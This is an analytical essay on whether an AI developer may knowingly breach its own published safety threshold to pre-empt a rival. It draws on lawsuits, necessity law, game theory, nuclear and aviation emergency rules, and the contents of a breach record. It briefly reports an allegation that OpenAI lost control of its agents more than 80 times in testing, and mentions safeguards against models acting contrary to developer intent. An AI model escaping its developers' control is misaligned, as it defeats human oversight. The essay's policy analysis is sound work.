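In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had classed the model as "High" in cybersecurity. The group argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting contrary to its developer's intentions, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI denied any violation, saying that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the requirement only for models that could also act on their own over long periods, which it believed this one could not. It did not plead an emergency or point to a rival. A developer accused of breaking its threshold will probably argue first about what the threshold meant.

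The state itself brought a broader case in November, over the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents. The California Attorney General's Office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. The office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies and admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. These are allegations, and the internal policies may not be the same as the company's published thresholds.

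The state is relying on the laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. Nuisance law does not depend on a promise. It protects people from dangers that others create, even people who never dealt with the company, so Lab A could not escape it by revising its framework.

Three days earlier, Public Citizen and three other non-profits had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. Swenson reports that they want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models. In their complaint, they reject reasoning like Lab A's: "No other industry is allowed to treat its own development of unsafe products" as inevitable. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) noted the next day that no court had ruled and no defendant had responded. An order against all the defendants would restrain several rivals at once,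 which no company's promise can do. But it would not bind a Chinese developer such as Moonshot, and a court is unlikely to decide a case of this size in six weeks.

### The necessity defence

If the state sued Lab A for breaking its framework, the company might plead necessity. This defence excuses people, such as Feinberg's hiker, who break the law to prevent a greater harm. In a California criminal case, the defendant must show that he acted in an emergency to prevent significant harm, had no adequate legal alternative, and did not create a greater danger than the one he avoided. He must also have reasonably believed that the act was necessary, and must not have contributed substantially to the emergency. SB 53 imposes a civil penalty, so a court would first have to decide whether the defence applied.

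Lab A would struggle to meet nearly every condition. A product launch planned weeks ahead, with prices and a marketing campaign, does not look much like a response to an emergency. In the main example of the previous section, the release would raise the overall risk from 8% to 10.7%, so Lab A would be creating the greater danger. It also helped create the race it wanted to protect the public from.

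The requirement that there be no legal alternative is the hardest to meet. SB 53 lets Lab A change its framework, so the company never needs to violate the framework to release the model, even if releasing it is the only way to save lives.

Courts have also demanded a direct link between breaking the law and preventing the harm. In *United States v. Schoon* (1991), a federal appeals court refused the defence to protesters who had disrupted a tax office in Arizona because they opposed American policy in El Salvador. Disrupting the office could not itself change that policy, and the protesters had lawful ways to oppose it. Lab A hopes to gain influence and then press for stricter rules, which is just as indirect. The defence would fit better if Lab A used its model for a few days to stop an attack already under way, and then switched the model off.

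### Decisions that others could make

Lab A does not need anyone's permission to keep its own model off the market, though some companies see a danger even in that power. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) quotes the French developer Mistral, which publishes its models' weights, as warning against "a handful of companies deciding, behind closed doors, what's safe for everyone else". But only the decision to release a model requires authority over other people's safety, because releasing it may endanger lives and withholding it adds no such danger.

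An outside body could first establish the facts about Rival B. A regulator with the power to demand test results could learn within days what Lab A would have to guess from leaks and job advertisements. It could also keep the information from Lab A, which might otherwise use it to compete.

The body could then decide whether Rival B should wait. This would be its most useful power, because stopping Rival B would usually remove Lab A's reason for breaking its threshold. The body would need to consider Lab A's release only if it had no power to stop Rival B. It could then allow the release for a limited time, to limited customers, and only after Rival B had launched. Anthropic's 2023 emergency clause required the company to consult governments but left the decision with its board.

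A government that wanted a powerful model for itself might be too quick to declare an emergency. Ryan (2026), in *When the Guardrails Come Off*, recounts how President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology in February 2026, after the company refused contract terms that it said did too little to prevent mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours. Ryan, who worked for three decades in countries recovering from conflict, warns that emergency powers tend to outlast emergencies. He proposes that independent bodies with security clearances review the safeguards on AI that governments use in secret. Such a body could also rule on a case like Lab A's, with less reason to favour either the company or the administration.

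If Lab A needed two weeks to prepare a launch, the body would have at most four weeks to test both models, hear from both companies and decide. Regulators have worked at that speed before. Britain's medicines regulator authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on December 2, 2020, 23 days after the companies announced their first efficacy results. It could do so because it already had the staff and the legal power to grant temporary approval, and had been reviewing the companies' data for weeks. An AI body would likewise need testers with secure access to leading models before any emergency arose. California's default schedule of one report every three months on the risks of models used inside companies would be too slow, because Rival B could finish and release a model between reports.

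The rules would also have to say what happens if the body misses its deadline. If a missed deadline counted as permission, a company could file a complicated application late and wait for the time to run out. The threshold should therefore stay in force until the body rules. That puts a heavy responsibility on the body, because if the emergency were real, people could die while it deliberated.

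## Whether one exception would undo the commitment

Suppose Lab A breaches its threshold for good reasons, and the breach prevents an attack. The company will still have to publish a threshold for its next model, and readers will remember that it broke the last one. If they conclude that developers abandon their thresholds whenever competition gets fierce, the breach could eventually lead to more deaths than it prevented.

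A threshold works largely by shaping what others expect. A rival may hold back an unfinished model if it trusts Lab A not to exploit the delay, and legislators may leave a matter to companies they trust to restrain themselves. Nobody will rely on a threshold they expect Lab A to drop under pressure. When no competitor is close, Lab A can keep its promise easily, so outsiders learn little from seeing it do so. They learn much more when Rival B is six weeks from a launch, because the promise then affects what Lab A does and Lab A is most tempted to break it.

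### A game of trust

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show how much developers must trust each other to keep to a threshold. Suppose two developers have published the same threshold, and each must decide whether to keep to it without knowing what the other will do. The invented scores below measure how good each outcome is for a developer, counting both its profits and its interest in avoiding a disaster.

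| | The other keeps its threshold | The other breaches |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | 4 | 0 |
| Breach | 3 | 2 |

Let p be the chance that the other developer keeps its threshold. Keeping is worth 4p on average, and breaching is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Keeping is better only if 4p is greater than 2 + p, so p must be above two thirds.

Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them may run off after a hare. Neither developer wants to cheat a partner it trusts, so each breaches only if it fears that the other will.

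An exception can therefore cause the breaches it was meant to answer. If each developer thinks there is an 80% chance that the other will keep its threshold, keeping is worth 3.2 and breaching 2.8. If the first developer then announces that it will make exceptions in emergencies, the second might lower its estimate to 60%. For the second developer, keeping is now worth 2.4 and breaching 2.6, so it breaches and creates the emergency the first was preparing for.

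How far trust should fall after a single breach depends on what outsiders can find out. Suppose they think there is an 80% chance that Lab A is principled and breaches only in real emergencies, which arise with 5% of new models. They think there is a 20% chance that it is an opportunist and breaches with half of new models, including whenever there is a real emergency. Before any breach, outsiders expect Lab A to keep its next threshold with a probability of 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 86%. After one breach, the chance that Lab A is principled falls to 0.04/(0.04 + 0.10), or about 29%, because opportunists breach much more often. The chance that it will keep its next threshold falls to about 63%, just below the two thirds that the game requires, so one breach undoes the commitment even if Lab A was principled all along.

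The result changes if an independent body confirms that the emergency was real. Both kinds of company would breach in a real emergency, so the breach is no evidence that Lab A is an opportunist, and outsiders can still expect it to keep its threshold 86% of the time.

Trust is not enough if a lone breacher gets 5 instead of 3, perhaps because the first company to sell a new model keeps most of the customers. The developers are then in a prisoner's dilemma. By breaching, each gets 5 rather than 4 if the other keeps its threshold, and 2 rather than 0 if the other breaches. Each therefore does better by breaching, whatever the other does, but if both breach they get 2 each when they could have had 4.

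Developers can sometimes escape the dilemma if they face the same choice with every new model. Suppose each will stop cooperating for good once the other breaches its threshold. A developer that breaches gains one point now but loses two in every later round, so keeping to the threshold is better as long as the chance of another round is always above one third. This deterrent fails if the developers accept each other's emergencies as excuses, because a breach then gains the extra point with no later loss. But if they never forgive a breach, one honest mistake ends their cooperation.

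Lab A's managers might answer that they have no trust to lose, because they are nearly certain that Rival B will go ahead. The scores support them on that point, since a company whose rival breaches earns 2 by breaching and 0 by keeping its commitment. But the scores cover only the companies and leave out the public, which may be safer with one unprotected model on the market than with two.

### Rivals that would rather race

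Karnofsky thinks the prisoner's dilemma does not fit today's competition, because some of the companies trailing the leaders would welcome another company's pause. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he declines to name these companies and acknowledges that the situation could change.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each developer would like to be the only one to breach its threshold, so a company that welcomes a competitor's pause may still be in one. The model stops applying if the company would also rather race than have everyone hold back. Suppose Rival B is behind and thinks it can catch up only by moving fast, so it scores 3 if both developers breach their thresholds and 2 if both keep them. No promise from Lab A will then persuade Rival B to wait, so there is no cooperation between them for Lab A's breach to destroy.

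So an exception does less harm than the stag hunt suggests, but only with rivals of that kind. Other developers may still be willing to hold back if Lab A does. Karnofsky himself would not want Anthropic to go ahead with high-risk systems if an industry-wide slowdown looked possible, and he thinks the leader in a race is often the most credible party to propose a draw. A leading developer that hopes to propose one has good reason to protect its reputation for keeping its word.

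### Five labs and one false alarm

Even developers that cared only about the public would breach their own safety thresholds too often if each judged emergencies alone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) describe the general problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. When several people can each take a step that affects everyone, and each relies on their own estimate of its value, the person who most overestimates the value of a harmful step is the most likely to take it. In 1859, for example, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia. Thomas Austin, a landowner who reportedly thought a few could do little harm, imported a dozen or two, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

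Another of their examples is closer to Lab A's case. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium might produce an explosion of unprecedented power, and decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he concluded that the Germans were probably working on a bomb and told colleagues, which set off Britain's atomic bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build the bomb, because he had come to think he had overestimated the German threat. Bostrom and colleagues say it may be too early to judge whether he was wrong to speak.

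If each of N developers has an independent chance p of wrongly seeing an emergency, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With five developers and p = 10%, this is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%. With the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues found to have safety frameworks, it would be 72%.

In this model, no lab is greedy, and each estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. Real developers profit from an early release, which probably makes false alarms more common. If each of the five labs were wrong 20% of the time, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 67%. But their errors would not be independent, because they hear the same rumours and read the same test results. If all five always made the same mistake, the chance of a false alarm would be only 10%, but they would all breach at once.

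Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should lower their willingness to act alone by enough to cancel the excess. They can do this by pooling their evidence or by each correcting their judgment privately. A sensible bidder at an auction bids less than her estimate of an object's value, because if she wins, she has probably overestimated it. Lab A should likewise ask how likely the emergency is to be real if no other careful developer sees one.

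Suppose the prior chance of a real emergency is one in five, and each of five labs recognises a real emergency 80% of the time and wrongly reports one 10% of the time when there is none. A lab that finds an emergency, and knows only its own result, should put the chance that it is real at about 67%. If it learns that the other four found nothing, working independently and with equally good evidence, the chance drops to about 0.5%. If Lab A has evidence that the others lack, such as a leaked document from Rival B, it should share it if it lawfully can and see whether they change their minds.

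The essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* objects that Bostrom and colleagues themselves admit the historical record does not clearly support their principle. Some whistleblowers and inventors did great good by ignoring a consensus. But Bostrom and colleagues also point out that the problem is more serious when nobody can undo the step. Even if Lab A took its model offline, an attacker would keep whatever they had already learned from it.

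### Exceptions that people can apply

In his chapter "Keeping Exceptions Exceptional in War", the philosopher Henry Shue, who studied with Walzer, compares a simple rule, never to target civilians, with a more refined one that permits targeting civilians who share the moral blame for an unjust war. According to Parsons and Wilson (2020), in *Walzer and War*, Shue finds the refined rule more attractive in theory but dangerous in practice. Soldiers act under great strain and cannot tell which civilians are to blame, so he thinks a rule without exceptions is the one they can follow.

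Lab A's managers have more time and information than soldiers do, but they too would find a refined threshold hard to apply. Under a rule like "never release without the safeguard, unless a less careful rival is about to release and our release would stop it", they would have to predict Rival B's launch date, the danger of its model and its response to a competitor. In the earlier calculations, a modest error in any of these could reverse the answer. The managers would also be making these predictions while their company stood to gain from one answer. A plain rule makes it easier to feel the reluctance that Williams valued, because people know when they are breaking it.

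Shue does not reject every exception. In *Fighting hurt*, a collection of his essays on torture and war, he considers exceptions for humanitarian intervention and for preventive attacks on weapons of mass destruction, but sharply criticises Walzer's exception for supreme emergencies. Bellamy also opposes Walzer's exception, which he thinks weakens arguably the most important limit just war thinking places on modern war.

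*Not making exceptions* (2009) argues that even Shue is too permissive about preventive attacks. A government that allowed them would need a standing bureaucracy to prepare them, and the article considers the risks of creating one far too great. An AI company could face a milder form of this problem if it set up a permanent team to watch rivals for emergencies, because the team might come to believe it was doing its job only when it found one.

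### An emergency that never ends

Britain's emergency, as Walzer dates it, lasted about two years, but the nuclear standoff that followed the war had no such end. Walzer writes that "supreme emergency has become a permanent condition." Under the policy of deterrence, each side tries to prevent a nuclear attack by threatening one in return. Walzer considers this threat immoral even if nobody carries it out, because the government making it intends, in some circumstances, to kill millions of innocent people. But he also thinks a country has no other defence against an enemy willing to use the bomb.

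He thinks deterrence lasted because it was easy to live with. It did not injure or confine the people it threatened, and most of them hardly noticed it. If it had been more painful, he suggests, governments might have found another way to avoid nuclear war. An unprotected AI model could be as easy to live with until somebody misused it. Customers would find it useful, the company would earn money from it, and nobody would feel the added chance of an epidemic.

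Competition between AI developers could also become a permanent emergency. If a careless company a few weeks from a launch is enough to justify a breach, and there is always such a company, Lab A may breach its threshold with every new model. The threshold would then apply only when Lab A had no serious competitors. Walzer notes that mutual disarmament would be better than deterrence, but that it requires two countries to cooperate, whereas either can adopt deterrence alone. Developers have the same difficulty with a joint slowdown.

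Walzer also says that a supreme emergency is "never a stable position" and that people must take risks to escape it. Shue (2004), in *Liberalism*, quotes this passage beside Walzer's remark about a permanent condition. He agrees with Walzer's call to take risks and rejects his willingness to settle for coping. On Shue's view, Lab A could not simply cite the same emergency again when its next model was ready. It would have to show what it had done since the first breach to end the race, and what it had been willing to lose by doing so.

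### Rules too strict to keep

The theologian Paul Ramsey feared the opposite mistake. He warned that if people become convinced that deterrence is wicked in ways that it is not, and see no way to avoid wickedness, they will "set no limits on it". He therefore proposed a form of deterrence he considered permissible, which was to threaten only military targets and let fear of the inevitable civilian deaths deter the enemy. Walzer objects that a strategist who relies so heavily on those deaths must accept responsibility for them. He thinks it better to admit that the threat is immoral than to rely on distinctions with so little moral content, because doing so would discredit the rules of war where they still make sense.

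AI developers can respond to an unworkable rule in a similar way. Karnofsky expects staff who find a safety requirement unreasonable to try to satisfy its wording and ignore its purpose. Testers might settle for easy questions, or treat an ambiguous result as reassuring. The company would never announce a breach, and outsiders would believe the threshold still held. A declared exception would do less damage, because people would at least know which model lacked its safeguard. Karnofsky also fears that companies with little interest in safety will call a strict policy ridiculous as soon as it becomes burdensome, and drop the whole idea.

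He dislikes the comparison between a safety framework and the mast of Ulysses' ship. In the Greek legend, Ulysses has his sailors tie him to the mast so that he cannot steer towards the Sirens, whose singing lures ships to destruction. Ulysses knew about the Sirens before he sailed, whereas a developer must write its thresholds years ahead, when it may misjudge which dangers will matter and which safeguards will work.

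Karnofsky still wants changes to take some effort, though he would like the next revision to be somewhat easier than the last. He began pushing for Anthropic's new policy in February 2025, and the company adopted it a year later. A process that takes months gives outsiders some assurance that the company will not rewrite its threshold just because a rival is about to launch, which they would not have if managers could invoke an exception in an afternoon.

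A developer could also break its rule openly without writing an exception into it. Blum (2016) recalls that an independent commission judged NATO's 1999 intervention in Kosovo to be "illegal" but also "legitimate". The commission could excuse the intervention without rewriting the law, so it gave other governments no new clause to rely on. Following this model, Lab A would leave its threshold unchanged, admit the breach and let others judge it. This would not fully prevent imitation. In 2014 President Putin defended Russia's annexation of Crimea partly by pointing to what Western countries had done in Kosovo.

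### The frameworks in 2025 and 2026

Between 2023 and February 2026, developers loosened their rules about rivals in steps. Anthropic and OpenAI each wrote an exception for cases where a rival was careless, and Anthropic then withdrew its promise to pause alone. We would expect this pattern if each exception made the next one easier. But competition also grew throughout the period, so the companies might have made the same changes without each other's example.

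Anthropic's experience counts against the hope that a written exception will preserve the rule. The company had such an exception and gave up its promise anyway, without invoking the exception. Karnofsky says people treated the frameworks as hard unilateral commitments despite their escape clauses, which he had not expected. The exception therefore did little to relieve the pressure that he thought was distorting the company's decisions.

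Companies still showed some restraint after loosening their frameworks. Between August and November 2026, OpenAI paused some of its training and cancelled a finished model, and Anthropic held back new models until it could improve its safeguards. The attack on Hugging Face probably influenced OpenAI more than the wording of any framework did. A visible danger can therefore bring back some of the caution that companies have dropped from their written commitments, but a threshold is meant to make them careful before anything goes wrong.

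Khlaaf and West (2025), of the AI Now Institute, argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that talk of an arms race is itself lowering safety standards. They focus mainly on AI in weapons and critical infrastructure. In their view, AI companies and some safety organisations have used a supposed race with China and speculative fears of extinction to justify using AI that falls short of the standards for other dangerous technologies. They call the result a self-fulfilling prophecy, because a country that installs unreliable systems to stay ahead of its adversaries gives them new weaknesses to attack.

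They point out that American engineers developed strict limits for nuclear power during a real arms race. Chauncey Starr, who had worked on the Manhattan Project, recommended that nuclear power cause no more than 100 deaths a year per million people. He based this limit on the risks people accept in everyday life, so it did not depend on how safe Soviet reactors were. If Lab A's model added two percentage points to the yearly chance of a pandemic that would kill one person in a hundred, the expected toll would be 200 deaths a year per million people, twice Starr's limit, whatever Rival B was doing.

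The comparison has a weakness, because the superpowers were racing to build weapons, not power stations. Their weapons programmes took much greater risks with public health, including hundreds of open-air nuclear tests. For AI developers, the model that has to be safe is also the one they are racing to release.

Khlaaf and West also attribute the strict nuclear limits to the fact that engineers did not set them alone. Starr thought technical experts in a democracy should measure a risk and leave the public's representatives to decide how much of it to accept. In the nuclear case, elected officials and regulators helped decide. Lab A wrote its own threshold and can cancel it, so outsiders have to rely on the company's record, and a single breach can do great damage. Outsiders would have less reason to worry about one breach if a regulator had set the limit and could also enforce it against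 Rival B.

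## What must be recorded and owed afterwards

If Lab A goes ahead, outsiders will judge it largely by what it tells them afterwards. An independent finding that the emergency was real would preserve much of their trust, but such a finding requires a reliable account of what the company knew. Lab A would also owe something to the people it had wronged, however good its reasons were. A breach record can provide that account and acknowledge that debt by stating what the company knowingly broke, why, who decided, at what risk, and what it owes.

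Pilots, nuclear plant operators and governments sometimes have to depart from important rules, and lawmakers have told them what to report when they do.

### Permission to depart from a rule

The American rule for pilots is the shortest. Under US federal regulations (eCFR, *§ 91.3 Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*), a pilot facing an emergency that requires immediate action may deviate from the flight rules "to the extent required to meet that emergency", without anyone else's approval. The pilot must send a written report only if the head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asks for one. But according to FAA guidance, a pilot who departs from an air traffic clearance must tell the controllers as soon as possible and get an amended clearance.

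American nuclear operators had no such freedom until the 1980s. In 1982 their regulator, the NRC, explained that its regulations never let a plant depart from its licence, and that operators were understandably reluctant to do so in an emergency. The problem had come to light during the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, when operators needed to isolate some pressurised water tanks to keep nitrogen out of the reactor core, but the plant's technical specifications prohibited it.

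The resulting rule, 10 CFR 50.54(x) (eCFR), lets a plant take reasonable action that departs from its licence if the public needs protection immediately and no permitted action that would protect people equally well is immediately apparent. A licensed senior operator must approve the action first. The NRC's *Clarified Requirements When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* (2008) adds that if more senior staff are available, the decision passes to them, even if they hold no operator's licence.

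The plant must then notify the NRC as soon as practical, and within an hour at most, under eCFR's *§ 50.72 Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors*. While the event continues, it must also report whether its measures are working and any plant behaviour it does not understand. eCFR's *§ 50.73 Licensee event report system* requires a written report within 60 days. The report must include a narrative that readers familiar with nuclear plants, but not with that particular plant, can understand, together with the causes of any failures, the safety consequences, corrective actions, and earlier similar events at the plant.

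Governments have a comparable power under Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which lets a state depart from some of its obligations, or "derogate", in a war or other emergency that threatens the life of the nation. The state may do only what the situation strictly requires, and torture and slavery remain forbidden. It must keep the Secretary General of the Council of Europe, the organisation behind the convention, fully informed of its measures and its reasons, and say when the measures have ended.

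| | Pilots: 14 CFR 91.3 | Nuclear plants: 10 CFR 50.54(x) and (y) | States: Article 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | In-flight emergency requiring immediate action | Immediate need to protect the public, with no adequate permitted action apparent | War or other emergency threatening the life of the nation |
| Who approves | The pilot | At least a licensed senior operator, in advance | The state itself |
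| Notice | To controllers, as soon as possible, after leaving a clearance | To the NRC, within an hour | To the Secretary General, who informs other member states |
| Later report | In writing, if the regulator asks | In writing, within 60 days | Updates on measures and reasons; notice when they end |
| Who judges | The aviation regulator | The NRC | The European Court of Human Rights, when a case reaches it |

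Lab A could not use the nuclear exception. The NRC did not intend it for cases where there is time to amend the licence, and Lab A has six weeks to revise its framework. A review group had recommended that operators get agreement from NRC staff, if available, before departing from a licence. The NRC rejected this, partly because it would shift responsibility for safety away from the plant, and partly because the staff on site might not be qualified to judge. Neither reason is persuasive for Lab A, which has time to find qualified outsiders and could remain responsible for its decision after consulting them.

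A closer parallel is a notice of enforcement discretion. The NRC's *Notices of Enforcement Discretion* describes a process for plants that unexpectedly and temporarily cannot comply with a licence condition. Under NRC guidance, the plant is violating its licence, but the regulator agrees not to enforce the condition for a set period. The regulator still considers penalties for whatever caused the problem. If Lab A's safeguard was late because managers had moved engineers to other products, a regulator following this model could permit the release and still penalise the lab for the neglect.

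Human rights law offers more guidance on judging an emergency afterwards. The European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2023) explains that the court looks mainly at what a government knew when it acted, though it may consider information that emerges later. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Britain derogated from the convention to detain foreign terrorism suspects without trial. Reviewing the case in 2009, the court took note of the London bombings of July 2005. It accepted that there had been an emergency, but found the detention disproportionate because it discriminated unjustifiably between foreigners and British citizens. Lab A could likewise face a real danger and still be wrong to respond as it did.

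The court usually defers to a government's view that an emergency exists, but in 2021 it decided that Armenia had not shown that protests after an election threatened the life of the nation. In the 1969 case against Greece's military government, the European Commission of Human Rights found no emergency that justified the derogation.

According to the Council of Europe, a derogation takes effect only when the organisation registers it, so a government cannot act first and backdate its notice. Lab A could similarly give its record to an outside body before the release, so that it could not improve its reasons later.

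The convention does not require emergencies to be short, and Britain's in Northern Ireland lasted for many years. The court applies the test of necessity more strictly as a danger declines, but the danger from an AI race may never visibly decline, so Lab A should set an end date in advance.

The three rules are good models for explaining a departure, but none of them requires anyone to admit a wrong. A pilot or nuclear operator who meets the conditions has acted lawfully, and a state may derogate without conceding that it has restricted anyone's rights more than the convention ordinarily allows.

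### Open illegality, payment and dishonour

The legal scholar Oren Gross argued in "Chaos and Rules" (2003) that officials facing a grave danger may sometimes have to act illegally, but must then openly admit what they did. The public decides afterwards whether to approve, while the law itself stays unchanged. A legislature might indemnify the official, a prosecutor might decline to bring charges, or a jury might acquit. Or the official might lose office, pay damages or go to prison. Gross thought this uncertainty would discourage officials from breaking the law unless they believed the need was great enough to risk punishment.

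Lab A could follow this model by admitting the breach and leaving its threshold in force. It would then have to accept a judgment it did not control. Approval from customers or shareholders would not be enough, because they may profit from the release and do not represent the people it endangers.

The model's weakness is that a frightened public may approve too readily. In 1942 the US government forced more than 100,000 Japanese Americans from their homes. Congress quickly backed the policy with criminal penalties, and the Supreme Court upheld it in 1944. Congress apologised and paid compensation only in 1988. The public might forgive Lab A just as quickly if people believed the company had saved them from a pandemic. The record therefore has to preserve the evidence for later, calmer readers.

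Public approval would also leave open who should pay for the damage. The Minnesota Supreme Court considered that question in *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* (1910). In November 1905 the steamship Reynolds was unloading at a dock in Duluth when a violent storm made it unsafe to leave. The crew kept the ship tied up and replaced the ropes as they wore through or broke. The waves threw the ship against the dock and did $500 of damage. The court agreed that the captain had acted prudently, but it made the ship's owner pay because the crew had deliberately saved the ship at the dock owner's expense. Two judges dissented because they thought a dock owner takes on the risk of storms by accepting ships.

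Lab A's lawyers could argue that this case is different. The shipowner was protecting its own property, whereas Lab A would claim to be protecting the public, and courts have traditionally been more lenient towards people who destroy property to save a city. But Lab A would also be making money, and it should at least give that up, just as the shipowner could not keep the whole benefit of a ship saved at the dock owner's expense.

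The payment in *Vincent* was compensation for damage, not a punishment, and the court did not suggest that the captain had broken his word to anyone. Lab A would have broken a promise as well as imposed a risk, so paying for the damage would settle only part of what it owed.

In *Just and Unjust Wars*, Walzer describes a third response, which was how Britain treated its air force's Bomber Command after the war. Arthur Harris, who led it from February 1942, carried out most of the bombing of German cities. He did not receive the peerage that other leading commanders did, and the bomber crews, more than 55,000 of whom had died, received no campaign medal of their own. Walzer saw this as the country's way of dissociating itself from the bombing. Churchill never admitted that the bombing had been wrong, and Walzer thought that, without such an admission, withholding these honours did a little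 to restore respect for the rules of war.

Walzer also thought it unfair. Ministers had approved the attacks on cities before Harris took command, and Churchill kept his reputation. Walzer would have preferred Churchill to praise the crews' courage while acknowledging that nobody could take pride in what they had done. The dishonour did not last. Harris became a baronet in 1953, admirers put up a statue of him in London in 1992, and surviving crew members became eligible for a special clasp in 2013.

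A company could repeat this injustice by dismissing the engineer who launched the model and promoting the executives who ordered the launch. If the record names the people who made the decision, blame is less likely to fall on their subordinates.

### What developers already report

Anthropic's published policy contains more of the necessary procedures than people usually recognize. When Anthropic reports a departure from its stated safeguards, it must explain how this affected the overall risk. It also promises to review decisions to use certain powerful models internally between reports, and to discuss whether those decisions still appear reasonable given new information.

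Staff must be able to report suspected breaches to at least one executive who does not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. The company must promptly notify the board of any confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk. It "may" also tell the public, but does not have to. That discretion is too wide for a knowing breach, which the executives would have approved themselves.

In October 2024, Anthropic published a modest account of its own lapses. It had completed a set of tests three days late, had left some basic techniques out of others, and had not designed the tests in one area to show the safety margin its policy called for. It had also replaced some placeholder tasks without updating the policy, though an ambiguous passage might have required an update. Anthropic judged that all of these lapses posed minimal risk. It deserves credit for volunteering this, but it was judging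 itself, and it dealt with the late tests partly by extending the interval between them from three months to six.

The current policy provides for some outside checks. Anthropic commissions a yearly review of whether it has followed the policy's main procedures, though not of whether its decisions were good. If a risk report covers a "highly capable" model and has significant redactions, an outside organisation must review it. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request other reviews and must approve the reviewers, who may not have a financial interest in the company. The company asks reviewers to comment publicly within 30 days of receiving the report. They may criticise the company's conduct but may not publish its confidential information.

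Anthropic may redact a risk report to obey the law, protect intellectual property, keep dangerous information from the public or preserve someone's privacy. It must disclose that each redaction exists and tries to give a brief reason for it. At least 200 employees receive the full report. Before July 2026, the company had promised the full report to all staff with regular clearance, who now get a version with minimal redactions.

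GovAI objects that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, so for now it is effectively "grading its own homework". Anthropic attributes this to a lack of well-established organisations for wider outside review. GovAI replies that Anthropic could help create them, for instance by committing to work with them.

METR's findings in November 2026 support GovAI's concern. METR reviewed Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that the report understated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. In a separate report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR used internal data to estimate that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. A company's report can be too reassuring without anyone having lied, because its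 staff may choose a cautious measure or see less significance in their own data than an outsider would.

The same episode shows a limit of outside review. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it could help other developers speed up their research. Readers had to take METR's word for what that evidence showed. METR's word was still better than Anthropic's, since METR had seen the evidence and had no product to sell. But METR could see it only because Anthropic had agreed to share it, so the outside reviewer of a breach record should have a right to see the evidence.

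### Protecting people who object

Some of the best evidence about a breach of a safety threshold will come from employees who opposed it. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

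The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company told him the problem was how he communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The public evidence does not settle who is right. A company can have good reasons to dismiss someone who mishandles secrets, particularly if the secrets concern weapons or unreleased models. But even if OpenAI did nothing wrong, other employees may now hesitate to tell an evaluator something unwelcome, because they cannot be sure which disclosures could get them dismissed.

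Anthropic promises to protect staff from retaliation if they report noncompliance, and not to use non-disparagement clauses that would stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public. Since February 2026, its staff have also been able to make informal inquiries about possible violations, according to its log of changes. These protections are useful, but they don't rule out a dispute like the one at OpenAI, in which the company says it is punishing an employee for how they shared information and the employee says it is for what they said.

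Before the release, Lab A could reduce that uncertainty by agreeing in writing what its staff may tell the outside reviewer. Anyone who objected could then give the reviewer a statement directly, without a manager editing it. For a year after the release, Lab A should not dismiss an objector unless someone outside its management has examined the reasons. It could still dismiss an objector who published instructions for making a weapon.

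### The contents of a breach record

The record should begin with the text of the threshold and a plain statement that the company broke it, without euphemisms such as "departure from usual practice" for the release. It should also include the board's reasons for breaking the threshold instead of revising it.

The company must also record what it estimated at the time: how likely the rival was to release its model, how dangerous each model was, and how likely the breach was to prevent the rival's release. Each estimate needs a number and the evidence the company had for it. Phrases like "a serious risk" would let the company claim afterwards that it had been right whatever happened.

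The company should then list the alternatives it tried, with dates and replies, and give its reason for rejecting any it did not try. Each entry should be specific enough for an investigator to check, such as a letter to a named government office on a given date, rather than a general claim to have "engaged with stakeholders".

A section on the decision should list everyone who voted, how they voted, and what they stood to gain, including shares, options and any bonus tied to the launch. It should give objections in the objectors' own words, because a summary by the winning side is likely to make them sound weaker.

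The company must also state the absolute risk before it mentions what rivals would have done, though it can put the marginal risk beside the absolute figure. It should say who bears the risk and whether anyone asked them. The risk of a biological weapon falls on people all over the world, and those in countries with few hospitals would probably suffer most.

The record should also give the date the exception ends, the events that would end it sooner, and the steps for returning to compliance. If the company wants more time, it should have to file a new record and get an outsider's approval.

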